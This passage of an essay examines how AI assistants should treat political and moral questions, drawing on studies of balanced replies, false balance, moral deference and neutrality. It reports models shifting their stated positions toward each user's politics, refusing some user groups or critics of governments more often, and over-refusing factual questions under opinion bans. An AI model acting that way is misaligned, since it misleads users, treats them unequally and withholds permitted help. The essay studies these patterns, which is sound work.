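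Developers can train a model to cover a range of views. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, compare each reply with a list of reference viewpoints, matching every viewpoint to at most one statement in the reply. The reward is a weighted sum of the share of reference viewpoints matched and the share of the reply's statements that are distinct, plus a small bonus for following the format. If a reply makes four statements, two of which repeat each other, and matches three of five reference viewpoints, its coverage is 0.6 and its distinctness 0.75. Rewarding distinctness discourages the model from repeating the same view in different words. On an automated test, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 27 when prompted to give several perspectives, and 47 after training. However, a language model wrote the original reference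 viewpoints and people only reviewed them, so the method trains a small model to match a range of views that another model generated.

### Replies that both sides approve of

Stray and colleagues look for replies that people on opposite sides both accept, instead of trying to cover every view. They tested this in May 2026 with 7,434 participants in the United States on 20 values and policy issues, including abortion, gun control and the death penalty.

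For each issue, the researchers took ten questions, ranging from neutral to strongly partisan, from Reddit posts. Five models answered each question in their usual way. GPT-5.4 also wrote three more replies: one for each side, and a balanced one that gave each side a short paragraph and closed with a sentence on trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. Participants gave their position on four issues, then read one reply on each without knowing which model had written it. They rated their agreement with statements such as "I approve of this AI response". On the resulting scale, 0 means strong disagreement, 0.5 is neutral and 1 means strong agreement.

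The goal is *maximum equal approval*. The researchers first discard any reply if another gets more approval from one side and at least as much from the other. From the remaining replies, they choose the one with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval. Without the first step, they could end up choosing a reply that both sides dislike equally, because its gap would be zero.

| Reply | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Issues on which it was best |
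|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| Conservative side only | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| Liberal side only | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, usual reply | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, usual reply | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT-5.4, usual reply | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok 4.1, usual reply | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, usual reply | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |

Grok's usual reply had as small a gap between the two sides as the balanced one, but both sides liked it less. The balanced reply won on 12 of the 20 issues. On average, its approval was less than 10% below that of a reply taking the rater's own side. People rated it at most 2% lower for fairness than the reply that agreed with them.

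Balanced replies did much worse on some issues. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14% on moving money from the police to social services. The researchers attribute these drops to people objecting to the other side being included at all. One participant wrote that there was no place for school vouchers and that the other side was simply wrong. Still, balanced replies received very low ratings only 4% of the time, compared with 14% for one-sided replies and 7% for the models' usual replies.

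This is good evidence that users would accept an assistant that lays out two sides. It is weaker evidence that balance made the replies do better than the usual ones, because the balanced replies also had a fixed, brief format that the usual ones lacked. The study also included only two sides per issue, so it did not represent anyone like the supporters of view C.

People can also approve of replies that are inaccurate. Stray and colleagues expect people to object to misleading arguments from the other side, which would make replies more accurate, but they leave this for later work. In persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people who heard more false claims hardly noticed, which is discouraging.

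The researchers accept that a developer might prefer approval in proportion to the size of each side. If the public were 60% conservative and 40% liberal on an issue, the ratio of conservative to liberal approval would need to be three to two. In their figures, the balanced reply has a ratio of about one to one, and the reply that argues only the conservative side comes closest to the target, at 0.74 to 0.48. A reply that covered both views but gave the majority a longer paragraph might also reach that ratio, but on these averages, proportional approval would reward a reply that left the minority out. Stray and colleagues see the protection of smaller groups as an advantage of equal approval.

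### False balance

Giving two views paragraphs of equal length suggests that the cases for them are equally strong, which is misleading when the evidence is lopsided. In 2004, Maxwell and Jules Boykoff published a study of how four leading American newspapers covered climate change between 1988 and 2002. About half of the articles they sampled gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that it was entirely natural, long after most climate scientists had accepted a human contribution.

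If an assistant gives equal space to a fringe theory, adding a percentage at the end to show the real balance of opinion may not correct the impression that experts are divided. In experiments published in 2016, the psychologist Derek Koehler showed people how many economists on a panel agreed or disagreed with a claim. People who also read a comment from an economist on each side thought the experts were more divided than did people who saw only the numbers.

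The objection is weaker when the disagreement is about values. The participant who rejected school vouchers complained about balance, but he and voucher supporters disagree partly about what parents and the state owe children, and no evidence shows which side is right about that. Participants complained of false both-sides-ism more often about the balanced replies than about the models' usual ones. Some of those complaints may have been justified, and others may only have meant that the rater disagreed.

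Laying out the range of views doesn't require giving each one equal space. Wikipedia's rule on *due weight* requires editors to cover each significant view in proportion to its prominence in reliable published sources. The rule expressly excludes how common a view is among the public or among editors. A belief held by a tenth of the public can therefore get no space in an article if reliable sources ignore it. Wikipedia's main article on the Earth does not present the flat Earth as a serious possibility.

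Wikipedia's rule of weighting views by their prominence in reliable sources handles false balance well on facts. On values, it gives power to the academics and journalists who write those sources, and they are not a cross-section of the public. Wikipedia's volunteers also argue about which sources are reliable, so part of the dispute over views becomes a dispute over sources. Stray and colleagues point out a further difficulty for assistants, which have to answer whatever people ask, including questions on which nobody has published anything.

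The BBC's standard is *due impartiality*, meaning impartiality appropriate to the subject, the type of programme and the audience's expectations. It does not require equal time for every view. In 2011 the geneticist Steve Jones reviewed the BBC's science coverage and concluded that producers sometimes applied the standard too rigidly, giving marginal opinions on settled science more attention than they deserved.

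During election campaigns, the BBC takes parties' past and current support into account when it divides coverage between them. Before the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, it instead aimed for a broad balance between the two campaigns. The difference makes sense, since a party's support is news in an election because it shows who might govern, whereas voters in the referendum had to compare two cases.

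### Dividing one reply

The question about compulsory voting shows how much it matters how a reply divides its space. The first two replies below are about the same length. The third goes through the factual claims and gives most of its space to the ones researchers have tested.

| Rule | Reply |
|---|---|
| Equal room | "Some people say the right to vote includes the right to stay at home, and that reluctant voters choose carelessly. Others say that politicians neglect people who don't vote, and that a small fine is a light burden. Others would compel only first-time voters, because people who vote once may get used to it and carry on." |
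| Room by population share | "Some people say the right to vote includes the right to stay at home, that reluctant voters choose carelessly, that fines hit the poor hardest and that staying away can be a protest. Others say that politicians neglect people who don't vote, and that a small fine is a light burden. Others would compel only first-time voters." |
| Room by evidence | "Compulsion raises turnout: in Australia it went from 59% in 1922 to 91% in 1925, after voting became compulsory. How far higher turnout changes policy is less clear. There is little sign that compulsion builds a lasting habit, since turnout in one Swiss canton fell back when compulsion ended. No study can show whether the state may make people vote." |

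Giving each view equal room gives the user a reason for each one, but it presents the claim about habit as confidently as any other, even though Swiss research by the political scientist Michael Bechtel and his colleagues casts doubt on it. The balance also depends on how the developer lists the views. If view B were split into two views, one with a fine and one without, the case for compelling everyone would get half of the reply instead of a third.

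Dividing the space by population share avoids that problem, because splitting a view also splits its supporters. But the number of good arguments for a view doesn't grow with the number of people who hold it. View A gets four arguments in the second reply and view C gets none, so a user can't tell why anyone would favour C. She also can't tell whether A gets more space because it is popular or because the case for it is stronger.

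The third reply is the most informative about the facts, but it leaves out the main reason for view A. No turnout study could support the claim that people have a right not to vote, so strictly allotting space by evidence would exclude that claim, however many people found it decisive.

A better reply would state the main moral reason for each view at about equal length and cite the Australian and Swiss findings alongside the claims they bear on. If the user wanted to know how common the views were, it would add the 60/30/10 split in one sentence. This wouldn't suggest that the majority is right about voting, as extra arguments for view A might.

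## Should the assistant give its own considered answer, or none?

A user who has read a fair account of all three views on compulsory voting may still ask the assistant which one is best. The assistant can then give a considered answer with its reasons, or it can abstain. Developers lean towards having the assistant abstain on politics. Anthropic, for example, tells Claude Opus 4.7 to be cautious about sharing opinions where debate is ongoing, in a prompt reproduced in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026).

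### Reasons to give a judgement

Informed people can disagree about a question even when some answers are better than others. For instance, allowing blank ballots weakens one of the objections to compulsory voting. An assistant that lays out the range of views can mention this, but it doesn't say which case is stronger after considering all the replies.

Someone who asks a well-read friend whether to report a colleague for padding his expenses wants the friend's judgement, not a survey of ethical theories, and a user who asks an assistant for its opinion wants the same. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) argues that the advice models give lacks the prescriptive force that any particular community would expect. It cites research by Cheng and colleagues, who found that models tend to affirm both sides of a moral conflict. A model that tells a drummer he was right to practise at midnight,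 and tells his neighbour she was right to complain, hasn't given either of them a balanced view. Anthropic's constitution treats deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy, as a kind of cowardice, though it also calls for professional reticence from Claude on hot-button political issues.

Defenders of considered answers add that users can check the reasons and reject the conclusion. The evidence that people do this is mixed. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) found in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* that an AI's advice on everyday dilemmas was no more persuasive with good reasons than with none, and may have been less persuasive with bad ones. So users seem to catch some poor arguments, which they couldn't do if the AI gave only a verdict. But when the argument is good, they may be trusting the verdict rather than the reasons.

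Another defence is that an open opinion is more candid than a hidden one. An assistant that never takes sides can still influence users by what it mentions. *AI in the Gray* (Ghafouri, 2023) describes a study that counted the arguments in GPT-3.5's replies to controversial questions. Left-wing and right-wing arguments were about equally common on economics, but libertarian arguments outnumbered authoritarian ones on social questions. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) reports that a *Washington Post* analysis found clear leanings in many assistants' answers, and that ChatGPT's leaned most often to the left.

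Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six assistants. In those about abortion, the user revealed a political view over several messages, then asked whether abortion should be legal and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two models scored the replies from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Google's Gemma declined to take a side all 900 times the user asked. But its earlier replies to strongly liberal users had leaned toward legal abortion, reaching 7.0 before returning to the midpoint. Timoneda calls this part of the analysis exploratory, but it suggests that a rule against stating opinions doesn't stop an assistant from leaning toward the user's side elsewhere in the conversation.

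But an assistant can be candid about an opinion only if it has a stable one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took a position in over 90% of its answers on abortion. Those positions averaged 8.4 for strongly liberal users, 4.8 for strongly conservative users and 6.8 for users who had revealed nothing. A considered answer to a question about the law should be the same whoever asks, so GPT-5.5 would mislead users if it presented any of these positions as the result of weighing the arguments, which were the same each time.

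### Taking a moral view on trust

Philosophers asked whether people should get their moral views from a machine before this was possible. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app called Google Morals that answers ethical questions as Google Maps gives directions. A user asks it whether the pleasure of a steak outweighs an animal's suffering, then believes the answer. Howell sees nothing wrong with depending on Google Maps but thinks there is something wrong with depending on Google Morals, even if moral questions have true answers that some people know.

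*What's Wrong with Moral Deference?*, by the philosopher Sarah McGrath, compares two people who defer to someone else's judgment. Luc asks a geography expert where Tartu is, and when she says Estonia, he can simply believe her. Melanie asks a knowledgeable friend whether eating meat is wrong, hears that it is, and adopts the belief without asking why. McGrath takes as a starting point that something is wrong with Melanie's kind of deference that isn't wrong with Luc's. Anyone who thinks moral facts are as objective as geographical ones has to explain the difference.

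Alison Hills explains this by the value of moral understanding. Ana had that understanding about compulsory voting, but Beth, who took the assistant's word, did not. In *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013), she adds that people acquire understanding by practice, as they learn to swim, so a friend can't just give it to them. Understanding also affects the moral worth of a person's actions. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because somebody told him to does the right thing, but not in response to the reasons that make it right.

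Howell's own explanation concerns character. A belief that someone takes on trust may be unconnected to their feelings, motives and other beliefs. Melanie may now believe that eating meat is wrong and still see nothing wrong with the steak in front of her. Hills replies that the connection could come later, and that a true belief may be a good place to start.

Sliwa's *In defense of moral testimony* (2012) argues that relying on other people's moral judgement is ordinary and often wise. In one example, a couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more towards their wedding, and they ask a friend because they would gain if the answer were yes. In another, a girl can't tell whether her friends are teasing a new classmate or bullying her, and asks someone else because loyalty may be distorting her judgement. Thinking further after hearing the advice could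 let the same bias affect the decision. Enoch's *A Defense Of Moral Deference* (2014) adds that the harm from a moral mistake falls on other people, so someone who ignores a more reliable adviser in order to decide for herself is taking a risk with their interests. Hills (2013) leaves room for such cases, since she holds that trusting moral testimony is usually less than ideal but not always unacceptable.

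Sliwa's defence is of limited help to an assistant, because she argues that testimony isn't a reliable source of belief on any controversial question, moral or not. If experts disagree about whether a painting is a real Monet, its owner can't settle the matter by believing one of them, because he has no way of telling which is right. Melanie could have asked another thoughtful friend and come away with the opposite belief. On Sliwa's account, a user shouldn't conclude that euthanasia ought to be legal just because an assistant says so, since another company's assistant might say the opposite. *Recognition Without Authorization* cites work by Sachdeva and van Nuenen, who found low agreement between models even on everyday dilemmas.

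The couple's friend is also useful because she has no stake in the answer and isn't trying to please them. Training on human approval can make an assistant more inclined to tell users what they want to hear.

These arguments are against adopting a verdict on trust, so an assistant could still offer a judgement for the user to examine. Howell's distinctions between kinds of deference help show how. Relying on someone for facts, as Beth might for the effect on turnout, seems unproblematic to him. He is somewhat more troubled when a believer asks her priest whether to lie to her parents about how good they were as parents. She already thinks that lying is wrong and that she should honour them, and the priest works out which of these values takes priority. Howell is most troubled when she asks the priest what to value.

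An assistant can stay near the safer end of this scale by making its answer conditional. For example, it could say, "If you care more about equal political influence than about a small loss of liberty, the case for compulsion is stronger," and let the user decide which she values more. If she instead accepted the answer "On balance, yes," she would be accepting the assistant's weighting without seeing it. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai made a related proposal in 2025, that developers should design artificial moral advisers to inspire people to act well rather than to serve as authorities.

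### One adviser for millions of users

An assistant's considered answer goes to everyone who asks, whereas a friend's bad advice affects only a few people. In the simple feedback model, where a tenth of the population adopts the assistant's view in each period, an assistant that always argued for compulsory voting would raise its support from 30% to about 76% in ten periods (1 − 0.7 × 0.9¹⁰). Real effects are smaller and fade, and rival assistants might push the other way, but the direction of the push would still depend on what one company's model happened to conclude. A good minority view would spread faster than under proportional sampling, but a wrong conclusion would reach millions of people, and there is no agreed test that would expose a mistake on a question of values.

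The influence may be greatest in close or frequent use. In Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI generated content and who or what is responsible* (2025), the philosopher Henry Shevlin gives the example of a teenage boy who asks his AI girlfriend what she thinks of Andrew Tate. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use assistants, describes a group of conversations in which the assistant acted as a moral arbiter on spending, dating and careers. It told users what they "should" and "must" do, and they often adopted its commitments. The study singled out this pattern, so its description doesn't show how common such conversations are.

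University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports that people trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones in four studies with over 2,600 participants. This wariness may not protect them much, since ChatGPT's moral advice changed people's judgements even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Krügel and colleagues (2025) mention a simple remedy, which is to train chatbots to decline to give moral advice.

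AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* took a stricter position in 2023, arguing that chatbots should never express personal opinions. When its writers put 62 political statements to ChatGPT, GPT-4 declined to give an opinion on 52 of them and GPT-3.5 on 33. One reader objected in a comment that so many mundane subjects had become political that a ban on opinions would cripple an assistant. The examples included whether Covid vaccines work and whether nuclear power helps against climate change. Evidence can largely settle both questions, so a developer who bans opinions on "political topics" will also keep the assistant from answering questions of fact.

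### Neutrality by degrees

A developer might have its assistant abstain to avoid gaining too much influence, but Fisher and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no policy can fully avoid favouring some political viewpoints over others. On philosophical grounds, they argue that a commitment to neutrality already puts tolerance and civility above other values, that a moderate position between left and right is still a position, and that taking no position favours whichever side is stronger. They add that nobody could confirm an assistant was neutral, because its effects are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hard to know. They also describe technical obstacles. People with opinions write the training text and rate the replies, and a model that is balanced on average can still be one-sided in a particular reply.

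They conclude that developers should aim for approximations, borrowing from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality comes in degrees. They propose eight, four of which concern a single reply. Refusal means giving no answer, which they write as M(x) = ∅, where M(x) is the model's output for question x. Avoidance means giving a related reply that doesn't address the question:

dist(M(x), y\*) > k.

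Here y\* is the answer the user would prefer, dist measures how different two replies are in meaning, and k is a threshold. If a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools, an avoidant assistant might say that schools serve children between 5 and 18. Reasonable pluralism is close to laying out the range of views. Output transparency means giving a one-sided reply and labelling it as one-sided. A developer might present a considered answer this way.

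| Technique | Useful | Safe | Clear | Fair to all views | Respects user's control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Avoidance | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Reasonable pluralism | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Output transparency | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and some are debatable. The reply about the ages of schoolchildren is hardly useful to anyone setting a budget, and refusal is fair only if the assistant refuses both sides equally, as Fisher and colleagues themselves point out. Still, the table shows that both forms of abstaining are safer and fairer than a labelled opinion, but give the user less control.

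Fisher and colleagues also classified replies from four models that were current in late 2024 and January 2025 but no longer are. GPT-4o gave several viewpoints in 99% of its replies to questions asking for a political opinion. DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in about 21% of such replies, and Meta's Llama 3.3 did so in 8%. The researchers wanted direct answers to questions about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed several viewpoints 69% of the time and avoided the question 17% of the time. GPT-4o labelled the replies, including its own, and agreed with human checkers on only 75% of a small sample, so better labelling could shrink the gap between 8% and 21%.

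Neutrality also can't mean leaving users' beliefs unchanged. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* points out that an assistant trained to have no effect on beliefs would have to lie to stop people from changing their minds. Its own test is close to Stray and colleagues' equal approval because it requires people on each side to find their perspective fairly included. A reply that says nothing would fail this test.

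### Teachers and universities

Teachers have long had to decide whether to tell pupils their own views. Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy studied political discussion in American high schools for *The Political Classroom* (2015), and concluded that sharing a view is a matter of professional judgement that depends on the pupils, the topic and the teacher's aims. They also separate open questions from settled ones. A teacher who presents human-caused climate change as an open question misleads her class.

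Most assistants already draw that last distinction. In Timoneda's conversations, five of the six held firm with every user on climate change and on the wrongness of Nazism, even under pressure. The professional judgement is harder to copy. A teacher knows her pupils, can withhold her view until they have argued with one another, and has colleagues who disagree with her. An assistant may have only a single exchange with a stranger. But pupils can't leave the room, and their teacher gives them marks. An adult who asks an assistant for its opinion can ignore it or end the conversation, which makes giving an opinion easier to defend.

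Universities offer a stricter model. In 1967 a committee under the law professor Harry Kalven advised the University of Chicago not to take collective positions on political and social issues, except those that threatened its mission or concerned its own conduct. The committee described the university as the home of critics, not a critic itself. An official view on a war would put pressure on every professor who disagreed.

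An AI company has a similar reason not to announce a position on abortion. As Timoneda notes, people can quote an assistant's direct answer as the company's own. But the Kalven committee wanted the University of Chicago to stay silent so that its professors would be free to argue in their own names, and an assistant has no comparable group to argue when it stays silent. The comparison therefore supports silence only if users can easily find the arguments elsewhere or the assistant still presents them itself.

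### What silence costs

The claim that silence favours the status quo is true but fairly weak for a question such as compulsory voting. If a country has voluntary voting and most people support that system, an assistant that abstains changes neither the law nor public opinion, and it doesn't stop campaigners from changing them. A considered answer would help those campaigners only if it happened to favour their side, and otherwise it would help their opponents.

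The objection has more force when silence protects people in power. Slashdot's *New Free Speech Concern* relays an Associated Press report on a study that Meta's Oversight Board published in July 2026. The study tested ten commercial models with requests such as writing a critical pamphlet or a limerick. The models were more than twice as likely to refuse if the target was a leader or government that restricts speech. These requests didn't ask for the assistant's opinion, so a developer can keep the assistant's views private and still have it write such a pamphlet.

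Refusing to answer can also withhold information. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a minority group that can't find out what its rights are because the model refuses. This is a serious problem with outright refusal, but an assistant can decline to give a verdict on euthanasia and still explain where it is legal and what safeguards apply. Timoneda counts a reply as a refusal even if it describes both sides, so the high refusal rates he reports don't mean that users learned nothing. Gemma usually began with a long account of both sides, but when the user pressed, it replied that the question has no objective answer. That is a disputed claim in moral philosophy, and many people on both sides of the abortion debate would reject it, so an assistant commits itself to much less by saying "I'd rather not take a side."

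Answering only some users is harder to excuse than answering none, partly because a user who gets no answer can't tell that someone else got one. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position on abortion in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users, but in only 3% of its answers to others. Some of these positions were liberal and some conservative, so the model doesn't seem to have favoured one side's conclusions, but it did treat users differently. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek's V4 Flash and Mistral Small refused conservatives slightly more often. Timoneda also cites an earlier study by Urman and Makhortykh, in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian and 19% of those asked in English.

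A developer can check for this before release by running the same test on its own models, with the user's politics randomly assigned. The test is just as necessary for models that give considered answers, since GPT-5.5 rarely refused anyone and still gave liberals and conservatives different answers.

### Four short questions

Whether an assistant should give its own answer or abstain depends a good deal on the kind of question. The replies below are examples of what an assistant might say to someone who has given no other details.

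| Question | A good short reply |
|---|---|
| Is pineapple on pizza any good? (taste) | "I can't taste it, but if you like sweet with salty, you'll probably enjoy it. Try it with ham or chilli." |
| Should euthanasia be legal? (values) | "Supporters say that people should be able to choose how a painful illness ends. Opponents say that life isn't ours to take, or that sick people may feel pressure to die. How much do you think safeguards could reduce that pressure?" |
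| Does a higher minimum wage cost jobs? (disputed fact) | "It depends on the size of the rise. Moderate rises seem to cost few jobs. A rise that takes the minimum close to typical local pay is riskier, and economists disagree about how much." |
| Should I leave my partner? (personal) | "That's for you to decide, but I can help you think it through. What has made you ask now, and what would have to change for you to want to stay?" |

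Questions of taste give an assistant little to reason about. All six of Timoneda's assistants gave opinions on pineapple, which shows that their restraint on abortion was a policy rather than an inability. They also shifted their opinions towards the user's. On a scale from 0 (against pineapple) to 10 (for it), Claude averaged 4.5 with people who disliked it and 8.2 with people who liked it. This agreement does no harm, but a prediction based on the user's other tastes would be more useful. Reporting the share of people who like pineapple would help a host ordering for thirty guests.

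The best reply to a question about euthanasia gives the main reasons, offers no verdict by default, and helps the user work out what follows from her own values. If she still wants a judgement, the assistant could give one, along with the value it rests on and the best objection to it. A campaigner or a legislator could use a poll to learn where the public stands, but it wouldn't help someone decide whether the public is right.

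The assistant has more reason to give a considered answer on the minimum wage than on the other questions. Evidence bears on the question, most users can't read the research themselves, and philosophers worry least about deferring to others on matters of fact. If the assistant abstained, users would be left with what they had last heard from politicians. Reporting how the public splits on the question would add almost nothing, but a survey of labour economists would show users how unsettled the research is.

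When a user asks whether to leave her partner, the assistant has heard only one side of the story, from someone it may be inclined to please, so its verdict would be worth very little. Like the outside friend Sliwa describes, it can still notice something the user is too close to see. If she mentions that her partner hits her, the assistant should say plainly that she doesn't deserve it and tell her where to get help. Telling her what share of people would leave a vaguely similar relationship could only distract her from her own reasons.
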